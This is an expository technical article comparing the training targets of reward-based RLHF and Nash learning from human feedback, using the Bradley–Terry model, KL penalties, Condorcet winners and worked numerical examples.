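# When Nash policies of preference games coincide with reward-maximizing RLHF policies

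## Two ways to turn pairwise comparisons into a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) both train a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. The model's policy, π(y|x), is the probability it assigns to each possible response y to a prompt x. RLHF first converts the judgments into a numerical score for each response, called a reward, and then shifts the policy toward responses with high rewards. NLHF instead treats the judgments as the payoffs of a game between two policies, without computing rewards, and trains toward a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

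Both methods start from the same kind of data, so one can ask when they have the same target, meaning the policy each would reach with unlimited data and perfect optimization. How closely a particular algorithm approaches its target is a separate question.

### Comparison data and the Bradley–Terry model

To collect comparisons, a developer shows a rater a prompt and two responses and records which response the rater prefers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about an overdue assignment. The better response in their example suggests a polite apology and a new deadline; the worse one tells the student to plead being busy. Keep that prompt, and suppose a model has three candidate responses, all of them decent:

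- A is a complete draft email with an apology and a new date.
- B is a two-sentence reply.
- C is a list of points to cover, so that the student writes the email.

P(A ≻ B) is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers A to B. Raters must choose, so P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ A) = 1, and a response compared with itself counts as 1/2. Single comparisons cannot show whether a value of 2/3 means that two thirds of raters always prefer A, that every rater picks A two times in three, or some mixture. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that most methods in their survey take only these pairwise probabilities as input. Averaging over a policy π gives the win rate P(y ≻ π), the probability that y beats a response drawn from π.

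The Bradley–Terry model is the usual assumption about where the probabilities come from. It says that one reward function r lies behind all of them:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The odds that y beats y' are exp(r(y)) to exp(r(y')). One way to derive the formula is to assume that a rater perceives each response's reward with a random error and picks the response with the higher perceived reward. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the probability that the rater picks y is exactly σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ is the logistic function.

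Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are ln 4, ln 2 and ln 1, or about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Under Bradley–Terry, A then beats B at odds of 2 to 1, B beats C at 2 to 1, and A beats C at 4 to 1, so the three probabilities are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5. The third probability follows from the other two because the odds of A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. If raters preferred A to B and B to C at these rates but A to C at any rate other than 4/5, no reward function would reproduce all three comparisons under this model.

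### RLHF: fit a reward, then maximize it

RLHF has two steps, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in their standard form. The developer first fits the reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. For comparisons in which a rater preferred y_w to y_l, this means minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)).

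In practice r is a neural network, often the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, so it can also score responses that no rater has seen. With only three responses, each can have its own reward. If raters compare each pair 300 times and A beats B 200 times, B beats C 200 times and A beats C 240 times, the fit recovers the rewards above up to an added constant, because adding 5 to every reward leaves the differences between rewards, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues show that it also leaves the final policy unchanged.

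The developer then looks for the policy that maximizes expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π, μ).

KL(π, μ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected value under π of log(π(y)/μ(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets how strongly π is penalized for diverging from μ. Rafailov and colleagues include this penalty because the fitted reward is accurate only for responses similar to those that raters compared, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

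The maximizer has a closed form. Define π_r(y) = μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the sum of μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this definition into the objective and rearranging gives

E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π, μ) = β·log Z − β·KL(π, π_r).

The term β·log Z does not depend on π. The remaining term is never positive and reaches zero only at π = π_r, so π_r is the one best policy. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. (Some authors, Halpern and colleagues among them, write β for the inverse of this quantity, so that a large β means a weak penalty.)

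In the example, let the reference policy give A, B and C the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the untrained model favors the response raters like least. The RLHF policy then depends on β as follows.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy μ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| RLHF, β = 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| RLHF, β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
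| RLHF, β = 0.1 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

With a strong penalty, C stays the most probable response even though it has the lowest reward. As β shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to A. Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the closed form to train the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward. Its target is the same RLHF policy, so whatever is true of that policy is also true of DPO's target.

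### The preference game

NLHF uses the probabilities P(y ≻ y') directly. Imagine two players who each pick a policy, π for player one and π' for player two. Each policy produces a response, and a random rater says which of the two is better. Player one's payoff is the probability of winning,

P(π ≻ π') = the sum over y and y' of π(y)·π'(y')·P(y ≻ y'),

and player two's payoff is P(π' ≻ π). In the Bradley–Terry example, when the players always give one response each, player one receives:

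| Player one's response | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The game is constant-sum because the two payoffs always add up to 1. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same responses and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs. Voting theorists call it the Condorcet game, as *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) does.

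These two properties determine how much a player can guarantee. Any policy wins against a copy of itself exactly half the time. Player one therefore cannot guarantee more than 1/2, since player two might pick the same policy, and player two cannot hold player one below 1/2, since player one might copy player two's policy. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, the most that player one can guarantee in a finite constant-sum game equals the least to which player two can hold player one, so both amounts are 1/2. This is the value of the game, and some policy guarantees at least 1/2 against every opponent.

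A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In this game, a policy π belongs to an equilibrium, and is called a Nash policy, exactly when it wins at least half the time against every opponent. We only need to check opponents that always give one response, because the result against a mixed opponent is an average of those results. With the payoffs above, "always A" is a Nash policy because it ties with A and beats B and C. The RLHF policy also approaches "always A" as β goes to zero. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that this agreement holds for all Bradley–Terry preferences without ties.

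### Majority winners and majority cycles

Response A in this example is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to every other response. The term honors the Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered that such a winner need not exist. Liu and colleagues use his classic construction, which needs only three equally large groups of raters:

- One third prefer A to B and B to C.
- One third prefer B to C and C to A.
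- One third prefer C to A and A to B.

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each majority is 2/3. Every rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. The only difference from the Bradley–Terry example is that P(A ≻ C) is 1/3 instead of 4/5. No assignment of rewards can reproduce these majorities, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A).

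The game still has a solution, which is to give each response with probability 1/3. "Always A" now fails because C beats it two times in three, and "always B" and "always C" fail in the same way. Against A, the even mixture wins with probability 1/2 when it draws A, 1/3 when it draws B, and 2/3 when it draws C, for an average of exactly 1/2. By symmetry, it also averages 1/2 against B and C, so it is a Nash policy.

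A Condorcet winner can exist even when there is a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three of four responses form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them, with majorities of 53, 52 and 51 percent. But if there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle.

Voting theorists call a rule Condorcet consistent if it chooses the Condorcet winner with probability one whenever such a winner exists. The Nash policy of the game as described so far has this property. Suppose W is the Condorcet winner and some policy gives other responses a positive probability. Then "always W" beats that policy more than half the time, so that policy cannot be a Nash policy. The only Nash policy is therefore "always W".

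### Where the solution came from

Researchers have arrived at this Nash policy several times under different names. In voting theory it is called a maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, trace it to Kreweras, who in 1965 proposed a version that counts only which side wins each pairwise vote, and to Fishburn, who proposed the general version that also counts the margins. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, described it as an election procedure that uses the ballots to construct a lottery that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery" and then draws the winner from it. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, named it the von Neumann winner. They studied learners that repeatedly try out two options, such as two rankings of search results, and observe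 only which one the user prefers. Earlier work on that problem had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, and they wanted a goal that exists even when there isn't one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, first posted in December 2023, made it a training target for language models.

### The regularized game

Munos and colleagues also added a penalty like the one in RLHF. Their reasons are similar: an estimate of P(y ≻ y') is likely to be most accurate for the responses that the reference policy produces, and a developer may want to stay close to a policy already known to be safe. In the regularized game player one's payoff is

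P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π', μ),

where τ > 0 plays the part of β. The plus sign in front of the last term can look odd, as if player one earned something when the opponent strays from μ. It is there to keep the game constant-sum: what player two pays in penalty, player one receives. Player one has no control over that term, so the effect on each player's choice is the same as if both simply paid for their own distance from μ. The payoffs still add up to 1, the value is still 1/2, and Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Its policy is the regularized Nash policy.

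If the opponent's policy π' were fixed, player one would face the RLHF problem with the win rate P(y ≻ π') in place of the reward r(y). But at equilibrium both players use the same policy, so the win rate that policy maximizes depends on the policy itself. Win rates also lie between 0 and 1, while rewards can be any size, so setting τ equal to β does not make the two penalties equally strong.

### What it would mean for the two policies to agree

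Because of this difference in units, exact equality at τ = β is only one kind of agreement worth checking. The others can be defined using the tilt of a response, log(π(y)/μ(y)) up to a constant, which measures how far training has raised or lowered the response relative to the reference policy. For the RLHF policy the tilt is r(y)/β. Changing β multiplies all differences in tilt by the same factor, as changing the temperature does in the physical formula with the same form. The two policies are equal up to a change of temperature if some other choice of β would turn the RLHF policy into the Nash policy. A weaker agreement is that both tilt the same response upward the most, even if no choice of β makes the rest match. The tilt is a better guide here than the raw probability. In the row for β = 2 above, training has raised A the most, and C is the most probable response only because the reference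 policy gave it so much weight.

The answer can also depend on the policy class, which is the set of policies the model can reach. The formulas above let the policy be any probability distribution over the responses, separately for every prompt. A neural network has a limited number of parameters, so it can reach only some of these distributions, and an adjustment that makes A more likely for the student's question may also change what the model writes for other prompts.

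The question is then which preferences P, penalties β and τ, and policy classes make the RLHF and Nash policies equal, equal up to a change of temperature, or equal only in their top-ranked response.

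## The case that the two coincide: one reward behind all comparisons

If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, one reward function determines every preference probability, so the probabilities add no information about which response is best. The response with the highest reward beats every alternative, and an opponent can do no better than to give the same response. The preference game therefore seems redundant, since training toward the Nash policy would produce the same policy as maximizing reward, with more work.

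If we leave out the KL penalty, this argument is correct, and its proof is short.

### The proof for one prompt

Fix a prompt with finitely many responses. Let r* be the highest reward and T the set of responses that have it; T usually has one member. We claim that a policy is a Nash policy exactly when it puts all its probability on T, and that these are also the policies that maximize expected reward. We need only that σ(0) = 1/2 and that σ(t) > 1/2 whenever t > 0.

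1. *Every policy on T is a Nash policy.* Suppose π gives only responses in T. Whichever of them it draws, it beats an opposing response y' with probability σ(r* − r(y')). The difference r* − r(y') is never negative, so π wins at least half the time against every opponent.

2. *No other policy is a Nash policy.* Suppose π gives responses outside T a total probability q > 0. Take any t in T. An opponent that always gives t beats π with probability

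   P(t ≻ π) = (1 − q)/2 + the sum over y outside T of π(y)·σ(r* − r(y)).

Every σ in the sum is greater than 1/2, so the total is greater than (1 − q)/2 + q/2 = 1/2, and π loses.

3. *The same policies maximize reward.* The expected reward of π is r* minus the sum over y outside T of π(y)·(r* − r(y)). This equals r* when q = 0 and is smaller otherwise.

When T contains just one response, that response is the Condorcet winner, and always giving it is both the only Nash policy and the only reward maximizer. In the email example, A, B and C have rewards ln 4, ln 2 and 0. A policy that gives A 90 percent of the time and B the rest loses to "always A" with probability 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517. The mixed policy's expected reward is also lower than that of "always A" by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. Moving any probability from B to A makes the mixed policy less likely to lose and raises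 its expected reward.

The result is older than NLHF. Dudík and colleagues observed in 2015 that any Condorcet winner is the unique von Neumann winner, and under Bradley–Terry a unique top response is a Condorcet winner. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) state the result for rewards in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and credit it to Dudík and colleagues. Liu and colleagues (accepted at the *Annals of Statistics*) prove their version for language models in the limit where the KL penalty shrinks to zero, because developers usually set it low. They assume no ties, which is stronger than this result needs. Only ties at the top require some care, since ties between worse responses do not affect any of the three steps.

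### Ties at the top

Suppose there is a fourth response, D, a second draft email with the same reward as A, ln 4. A and D each beat the other half the time, and both beat B and C as often as A did before. "Always A", "always D" and every mixture of the two are Nash policies, and all of them maximize reward. The two methods still have the same set of solutions, but two training runs could end at different ones.

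A small penalty determines how each method divides probability between A and D, which have equal rewards. For the RLHF policy, the ratio of π(A) to π(D) is μ(A)/μ(D) times exp((r(A) − r(D))/β), and the second factor is 1 because the rewards are equal. The regularized Nash policy is the best reply to itself, so it has the same form with win rates in place of rewards: π(y) is proportional to μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ). Equal rewards imply equal win rates against any policy, so the ratio is again μ(A)/μ(D). The win rates of B and C stay below A's by at least a fixed positive amount as τ shrinks, so their probabilities go to zero. If the reference policy μ gives A probability 0.2 and D probability 0.1, then as the penalty goes to zero, both methods approach the policy that chooses A two thirds of the time and D one third.

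Swamy and colleagues reasonably object that reward models handle near-ties badly, but under Bradley–Terry the game has the same problem. If raters are evenly split between two options, a small estimation error can give one option a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximizes this reward will then ignore half the population. Likewise, if a developer estimates P(A ≻ D) as 0.501 when the truth is 0.5, A becomes the Condorcet winner of the estimated preferences, and the only Nash policy is "always A". The penalty protects both methods here, because the error amounts to a reward gap of 0.004, which at β = 1 barely changes the odds between A and D.

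### How little the proof needs

All three steps of the proof work unchanged for any strictly increasing link function F that has F(0) = 1/2 and F(−t) = 1 − F(t), such as the cumulative normal distribution, in place of the logistic function σ. The proof depends only on whether a reward difference is positive. The size of the difference affects how often the better response wins but not which response is best.

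Liu and colleagues drop the link function. In their definition, a reward captures the preferences if r(y) > r(y') whenever a majority prefers y to y', whatever the size of the majority. They prove that, without ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle. If there is no cycle, we can order the responses so that each beats all those after it, then assign decreasing rewards in that order. The first response is the Condorcet winner, so the policy that maximizes this reward is again the Nash policy.

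The two methods can agree even when no reward captures all the majority preferences, because a cycle among inferior responses need not change which response each method chooses. In Liu and colleagues' example, a Condorcet winner beats three responses that form a cycle. The winner also has the highest average win rate, so a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to equally frequent comparisons ranks it first, and both methods choose it.

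Suppose there are no ties, the fitted reward has a single highest response, ŷ, and there is no penalty. The RLHF policy then always chooses ŷ, and it coincides with the Nash policy exactly when ŷ is the Condorcet winner. This is the weakest condition under which the two coincide. If ŷ is the Condorcet winner, always choosing it is the only Nash policy. Otherwise, some response beats ŷ more than half the time, so always choosing ŷ is not a Nash policy.

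Whether that holds depends on the responses being compared as well as on the raters. Munos and colleagues prove that when both responses in each comparison come from the same policy π, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward reproduces every response's win rate against π, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. In the fitted model, a response with a higher reward has a higher win rate against π, so the fitted reward ranks responses by their actual win rates against π. The top response does best on average against the responses in the data, but it may not be a Condorcet winner, which has to beat every other response separately.

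Liu and colleagues show with five raters that the Nash and RLHF policies can differ. Two raters rank three responses X, Y, Z in that order, and three rank them Z, X, Y. Z is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the others by three votes to two. X loses to Z but beats Y by five votes to none. If the data contain the three responses equally often, the average win rates are 0.63 for X, 0.57 for Z and 0.30 for Y. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 0.31, 0 and −1.24 in the same order, so RLHF chooses X, while the Nash policy always chooses Z. The majority preferences contain no cycle, so some reward ranks the responses as the majorities do. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks X first instead because X's large win over Y outweighs its narrow loss to Z.

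How much that victory counts depends on the mix of responses in the data. If Y makes up a share p of the sampled responses, X's average win rate exceeds Z's by 0.5p − 0.1. When p is below one fifth, Z has the higher fitted reward and the two methods agree, even though the raters' preferences have not changed. Under a true Bradley–Terry model, changing the mix cannot reverse the ranking, because the same rewards fit every mix of comparisons.

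*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a more favorable 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF is Condorcet consistent if a single evaluator labels each pair. With one label per pair, every comparison is a complete win or a complete loss, so a Condorcet winner in the recorded labels has won all its comparisons and no other response can match its average. But one label is weak evidence about a whole population, since a response that 51 percent of raters prefer to each alternative will often lose some of its single comparisons.

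### From one prompt to many

The proof covers a single prompt, but a language model answers many. To extend it, we can follow Munos and colleagues and define the payoff between two policies as their average payoff over a distribution that gives every prompt a positive probability. A policy that wins at least half the time on each prompt also does so on average. Conversely, suppose π is not a Nash policy for some prompt x, so that some response y beats it there. An opponent that answers x with y and copies π on every other prompt would win on x and tie elsewhere, so it would beat π overall. A policy is therefore a Nash policy for the whole game exactly when it is one on each prompt.

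Expected reward is also an average over prompts, and the policy that maximizes it picks the highest-reward response to each one. Rewards don't need to be comparable across prompts, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every reward for the student's email, but not for a chess puzzle, changes neither the Nash policy nor the reward-maximizing policy.

The argument could fail if the policy class is limited, because the class may not include the copying opponent's policy. Dudík and colleagues define their version of the game over such a class, for example a set of decision trees, and treat each whole policy as one move with a payoff averaged over contexts. Their game cannot in general be solved as a separate problem for each context.

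### Doing without the game

That two methods share a target does not tell us which reaches it more cheaply. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, compared learning from preferences with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees rewards directly. They studied tasks with several steps, in which an agent passes through a sequence of states and raters compare complete sequences. For preferences with a reward behind them, they place a program between the raters and any standard reward-based algorithm. It works as follows:

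1. The program stores one sequence as a baseline and keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the answers so far.
2. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new sequence, the program checks whether those functions nearly agree on how much better the sequence is than the baseline. If they do, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, raters compare the sequence with the baseline repeatedly. The program converts the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting σ, returns the result, and discards reward functions that fit the answers badly.

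In the email example, A beats the baseline C 80 percent of the time, so A's reward is σ⁻¹(0.8) = ln 4.

Wang and colleagues prove that an algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards needs no more interaction with its environment than if it saw the rewards directly. The number of human comparisons it needs depends on the accuracy required and on how varied the possible reward functions are, but not on how long it trains. They conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than standard reinforcement learning. But the theorem assumes a known link function whose slope stays above a fixed positive level. The logistic curve flattens when one sequence is much better than another, so the bound on comparisons can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a sequence, though the authors conjecture that a better analysis would improve this.

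When no reward underlies the preferences, the same paper solves a two-player game instead and leaves open whether a single-player method would suffice. This contrast is the strongest technical support for using a reward where one exists.

Wang and colleagues also require the agent's actions to have predictable results, a condition that does not appear in the one-prompt proof. An example with numbers from another proof in their paper shows why. Raters prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability 0.7, outcome 2 to outcome 3 with probability 0.8, and outcome 1 to outcome 3 with probability 0.903. Bradley–Terry fits these with rewards 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A safe action always leads to outcome 2. A risky one leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and to outcome 3 with probability 0.39 (the printed proof swaps these two weights). The risky action has an expected reward of about −0.02, so a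 reward maximizer chooses the safe one. But the risky action beats the safe one with probability 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 0.505, so the Nash policy chooses it. The two policies differ because the agent cannot choose outcome 1 outright and must choose between lotteries, where the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order.

A language model writing a single reply meets the condition, since the text it produces is the outcome that raters judge. A long conversation may not meet it, because the user's next message is unpredictable.

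Swamy and colleagues, who advocate the game, also consider how much is lost by using it. Their algorithm trains one policy against its own samples and uses each sample's win rate as its reward, so it needs no separate opponent. They prove that the algorithm loses little when there is a clear best policy. If one policy beats all others by a sufficient margin, the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, instead of the usual 1/√T.

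Swamy and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated control tasks, such as moving a jointed body, not on language models. When a true reward decided every comparison, their algorithm matched or outperformed a method that kept refitting a reward model during training. When they flipped some labels at random, it did about as well in some tasks and noticeably worse in others. They suggest that fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise. A fitted preference model might do the same, they add, but they did not test one. So the results favor fitting some model to noisy labels, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from using a scalar reward.

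### What follows if the assumptions hold

A defender of RLHF can conclude that, where a reward exists, modeling it is better than modeling preferences. There is less to learn, since a reward for 100 responses consists of 100 numbers, while a full table of preferences has 4,950. A reward model can score a single response, whereas Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that a preference model needs at least two samples per prompt. The reward also stays fixed while the policy trains, but a win rate changes with the opponent.

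The proof relied on three assumptions:

- **One true reward.** A single reward lies behind all comparisons of answers to a prompt, and the developer has learned it accurately. The weaker condition on the top response can replace this, but a developer who has only the fitted reward cannot check that condition.
- **All policies allowed.** The model can give any distribution over responses, separately for each prompt. Munos and colleagues construct a Bradley–Terry example in which the two optima differ once the policy must keep a fixed ratio between two responses' probabilities.
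- **No penalty.** Training ignores the distance from the reference policy, or the penalty is close to zero.

Standard RLHF and NLHF both include a penalty, so neither meets the no-penalty assumption. In the game that Munos and colleagues proposed, the payoff is the probability of winning, and a penalty can make the two policies differ even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. If the payoff were the log-odds of winning instead, the policies would stay equal under a penalty of any strength.

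## The case that they differ even under Bradley–Terry: the effect of staying near a reference policy

The proof that the two methods coincide left out the KL penalty, so only the order of the rewards mattered. With the penalty included, moving probability away from the reference policy toward the best response increases the penalty, so the optimal policy keeps some probability on all the other responses. How much it keeps on each one depends on the size of that response's advantage, which is a difference in reward in RLHF and a difference in win rate in the preference game. These differences are not proportional, even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, so the two policies usually differ.

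### The two formulas side by side

Suppose player two uses the regularized Nash policy π*. Player one then faces the RLHF problem with the win rate P(y ≻ π*) in place of the reward and τ in place of β, and at equilibrium the solution must be π* itself. Writing ∝ for "proportional to", we get

- regularized Nash policy: π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ)
- RLHF policy: π_r(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

Conversely, a policy that satisfies the Nash condition is a best reply to itself, so it is the game's only equilibrium policy. Both formulas are standard. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) presents them side by side in this way. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) writes the Nash condition in terms of logits (log-probabilities up to a constant) and calls its solution a quantal response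 equilibrium, game theory's term for an equilibrium in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

Under Bradley–Terry, a response with a higher reward has a higher win rate against any opponent. So under both methods, the higher a response's reward, the larger its probability relative to its probability under the reference policy. This shared ordering is the weakest kind of agreement between the methods, and it holds however strong the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

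The Nash and RLHF tilts can still differ in size. Call P(y ≻ π*) − P(y' ≻ π*) the lead of y over y'. The Nash tilts of y and y' differ by this lead divided by τ, while their RLHF tilts differ by the reward gap divided by β. A lead differs from a reward gap in two ways.

First, the difference between the win rates of y and y' depends on the opponent. If both beat the opponent almost always, or both lose almost always, their win rates are nearly equal however far apart their rewards are. The difference is largest when the opponent's reward is halfway between theirs. For a reward gap of Δ, it is then σ(Δ/2) − σ(−Δ/2) = tanh(Δ/4).

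Second, the difference between two Nash tilts is always less than 1/τ, because tanh never reaches 1. The difference between RLHF tilts, by contrast, grows without limit as the reward gap grows. In an example from Vojnović, the better response wins with probability 0.73 when the reward gap is 1 and 0.998 when it is 6. The reward gap is six times as large in the second case, but the margin over an even chance is only about twice as large.

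### Two responses

With only two responses the opponent drops out. Let raters prefer A to B with probability p. Against an opponent that gives A with probability a, the win rates are

P(A ≻ π) = a/2 + (1 − a)·p and P(B ≻ π) = a·(1 − p) + (1 − a)/2.

Subtracting gives a lead of p − 1/2 for every a. The Nash tilts therefore differ by (p − 1/2)/τ. The RLHF tilts differ by ln(p/(1 − p))/β, because under Bradley–Terry the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds. The two policies are equal when

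β/τ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (p − 1/2).

| Preference p | Reward gap | Lead | β/τ for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 0.10 | 4.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.099 | 0.25 | 4.39 |
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.40 | 5.49 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.49 | 9.38 |
| 0.999 | 6.907 | 0.499 | 13.84 |

For a single prompt with two responses, some β always makes the RLHF policy equal the Nash policy. But the β that does this varies by prompt, and a developer chooses one β for all prompts.

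Suppose that on one prompt raters choose between two drafts of an email and prefer the first 60 percent of the time. On another they choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to an arithmetic problem and prefer the correct one 99 percent of the time. Let τ be 0.1. The RLHF policy then matches the Nash policy on the email only if β is 0.405. With that β, the Nash policy raises the log-odds of the correct arithmetic answer by 4.9 relative to the reference policy, and the RLHF policy raises them by 11.3. If the reference policy gives the correct answer only 1 percent of the time, the Nash policy gives it 58 percent of the time and the RLHF policy 99.9 percent.

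Matching the two policies on arithmetic instead requires β = 0.938, and RLHF then moves less from the reference policy on the email than the Nash policy does. The reference policy produces each draft half the time, while the Nash policy produces the better draft 73 percent of the time and the RLHF policy only 61 percent. Whatever the strength of its penalty, RLHF responds more to strong preferences than to weak ones, relative to the Nash policy.

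### When rewards are close: β ≈ 4τ

The ratio in the table approaches 4 as p approaches 1/2. The reason is that the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, where its slope is 1/4:

σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4.

If all the reward gaps are small, we can average this over the opponent's responses and get

P(y ≻ π*) ≈ 1/2 + (r(y) − E_π*[r])/4.

The opponent's expected reward is the same for every y, so it cancels when we normalize. This leaves π*(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(r(y)/(4τ)), the RLHF policy with β = 4τ. The result holds for any number of responses and any reference policy.

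The smaller τ is, the smaller the gaps must be. With two responses, the straight line overstates the lead by at most Δ³/48, and the error in the tilt is this overstatement divided by τ. For a gap of 1, the true lead is 0.231 and the approximation gives 0.25. The tilt is then off by about 0.1 at τ = 0.2, but by 2.4 at τ = 0.008, which is enough to change the odds between the two responses by a factor of more than ten.

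The factor of 4 is easy to overlook when one analysis covers both methods. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, study how quickly a learner approaches the RLHF policy under Bradley–Terry and the regularized Nash policy under general preferences. They use the same penalty strength for both and keep rewards between 0 and 1. Bradley–Terry preferences are a special case of general preferences, so a learner could apply either method to the same raters. Over that range of rewards, the RLHF policy's tilts would be roughly four to five times as large as the Nash policy's.

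When Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text, they tuned the penalty separately for each method, choosing 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for their Nash algorithms. With two responses, this ratio of 6.25 would make the policies match exactly if one response were preferred to the other with probability p of about 0.94. This is weak evidence about the right conversion, because they tried only four or five values for each method, used separately trained reward and preference models, and were not trying to make the policies equal. But it shows that developers who tune the two methods may end up with very different values for what looks like the same setting.

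### Three responses: no temperature fits

With three responses, even a single prompt can rule out a match. Suppose responses L, M and H (low, middle and high) have rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 9, taken from an example by Munos and colleagues. Under Bradley–Terry, M beats L with probability 2/3, H beats L with probability 9/10, and H beats M with probability 9/11.

H's reward exceeds L's by 2.197 and M's exceeds L's by 0.693, so the first gap is 3.17 times the second. Changing β divides both gaps by the same number and leaves the ratio at 3.17. The corresponding ratio of leads varies with the opponent:

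| Opponent always gives | Lead of H over L | Lead of M over L | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.400 | 0.167 | 2.40 |
| M | 0.485 | 0.167 | 2.91 |
| H | 0.400 | 0.082 | 4.89 |

L and M both usually lose to H, so M's win rate exceeds L's by only half as much against H as against the other two opponents. M's advantage is also smaller against an equilibrium policy that produces H most of the time.

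Suppose the reference policy is uniform and τ = 0.2. To find the equilibrium, we start with the uniform policy, compute each response's win rate against it, put those win rates into the formula to get a new policy, and repeat. After a few rounds the probabilities settle at 0.095 for L, 0.158 for M and 0.747 for H. To check, the win rates against this policy are 0.175, 0.278 and 0.588. Dividing them by 0.2 and exponentiating gives weights in the proportions 1 to 1.68 to 7.90. Dividing these by their sum, 10.58, gives the same three probabilities up to rounding.

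The Nash tilts of H and M exceed L's by 2.067 and 0.516, a ratio of 4.00. For the reward-maximizing RLHF policy, this ratio is 3.17 at every β, so no β can reproduce the Nash tilts. Matching the difference between L and H requires β = 1.063, matching the difference between L and M requires 1.342, and matching the difference between M and H requires 0.970.

| Policy | L | M | H |
|---|---|---|---|
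| Regularized Nash, τ = 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.158 | 0.747 |
| RLHF, β = 1.063 (matches L and H) | 0.092 | 0.177 | 0.730 |
| RLHF, β = 1.342 (matches L and M) | 0.128 | 0.214 | 0.658 |
| RLHF, β = 1.019 (same KL as Nash) | 0.086 | 0.170 | 0.744 |
| RLHF, β = 0.8 (the 4τ rule) | 0.053 | 0.125 | 0.822 |

The best of these matches are very close. The fairest comparison is at β = 1.019, where both policies have a KL divergence from μ of about 0.366 and the differences between them are too small for a developer to notice. The RLHF policy has the higher expected reward, 1.752 against 1.751. The Nash policy wins the direct comparison, but its win rate is less than 0.02 percentage points above 50%.

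Larger reward gaps make the disagreement matter. Keep τ = 0.2, but let the rewards of L, M and H be 0, 2 and 10, and let the reference policy μ produce them with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. H is now excellent but rare under μ. At β = 2.79, the RLHF policy again has the same KL divergence from μ as the Nash policy, about 0.457.

| Policy | L | M | H | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
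| Regularized Nash, τ = 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| RLHF, β = 2.79 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 3.01 |

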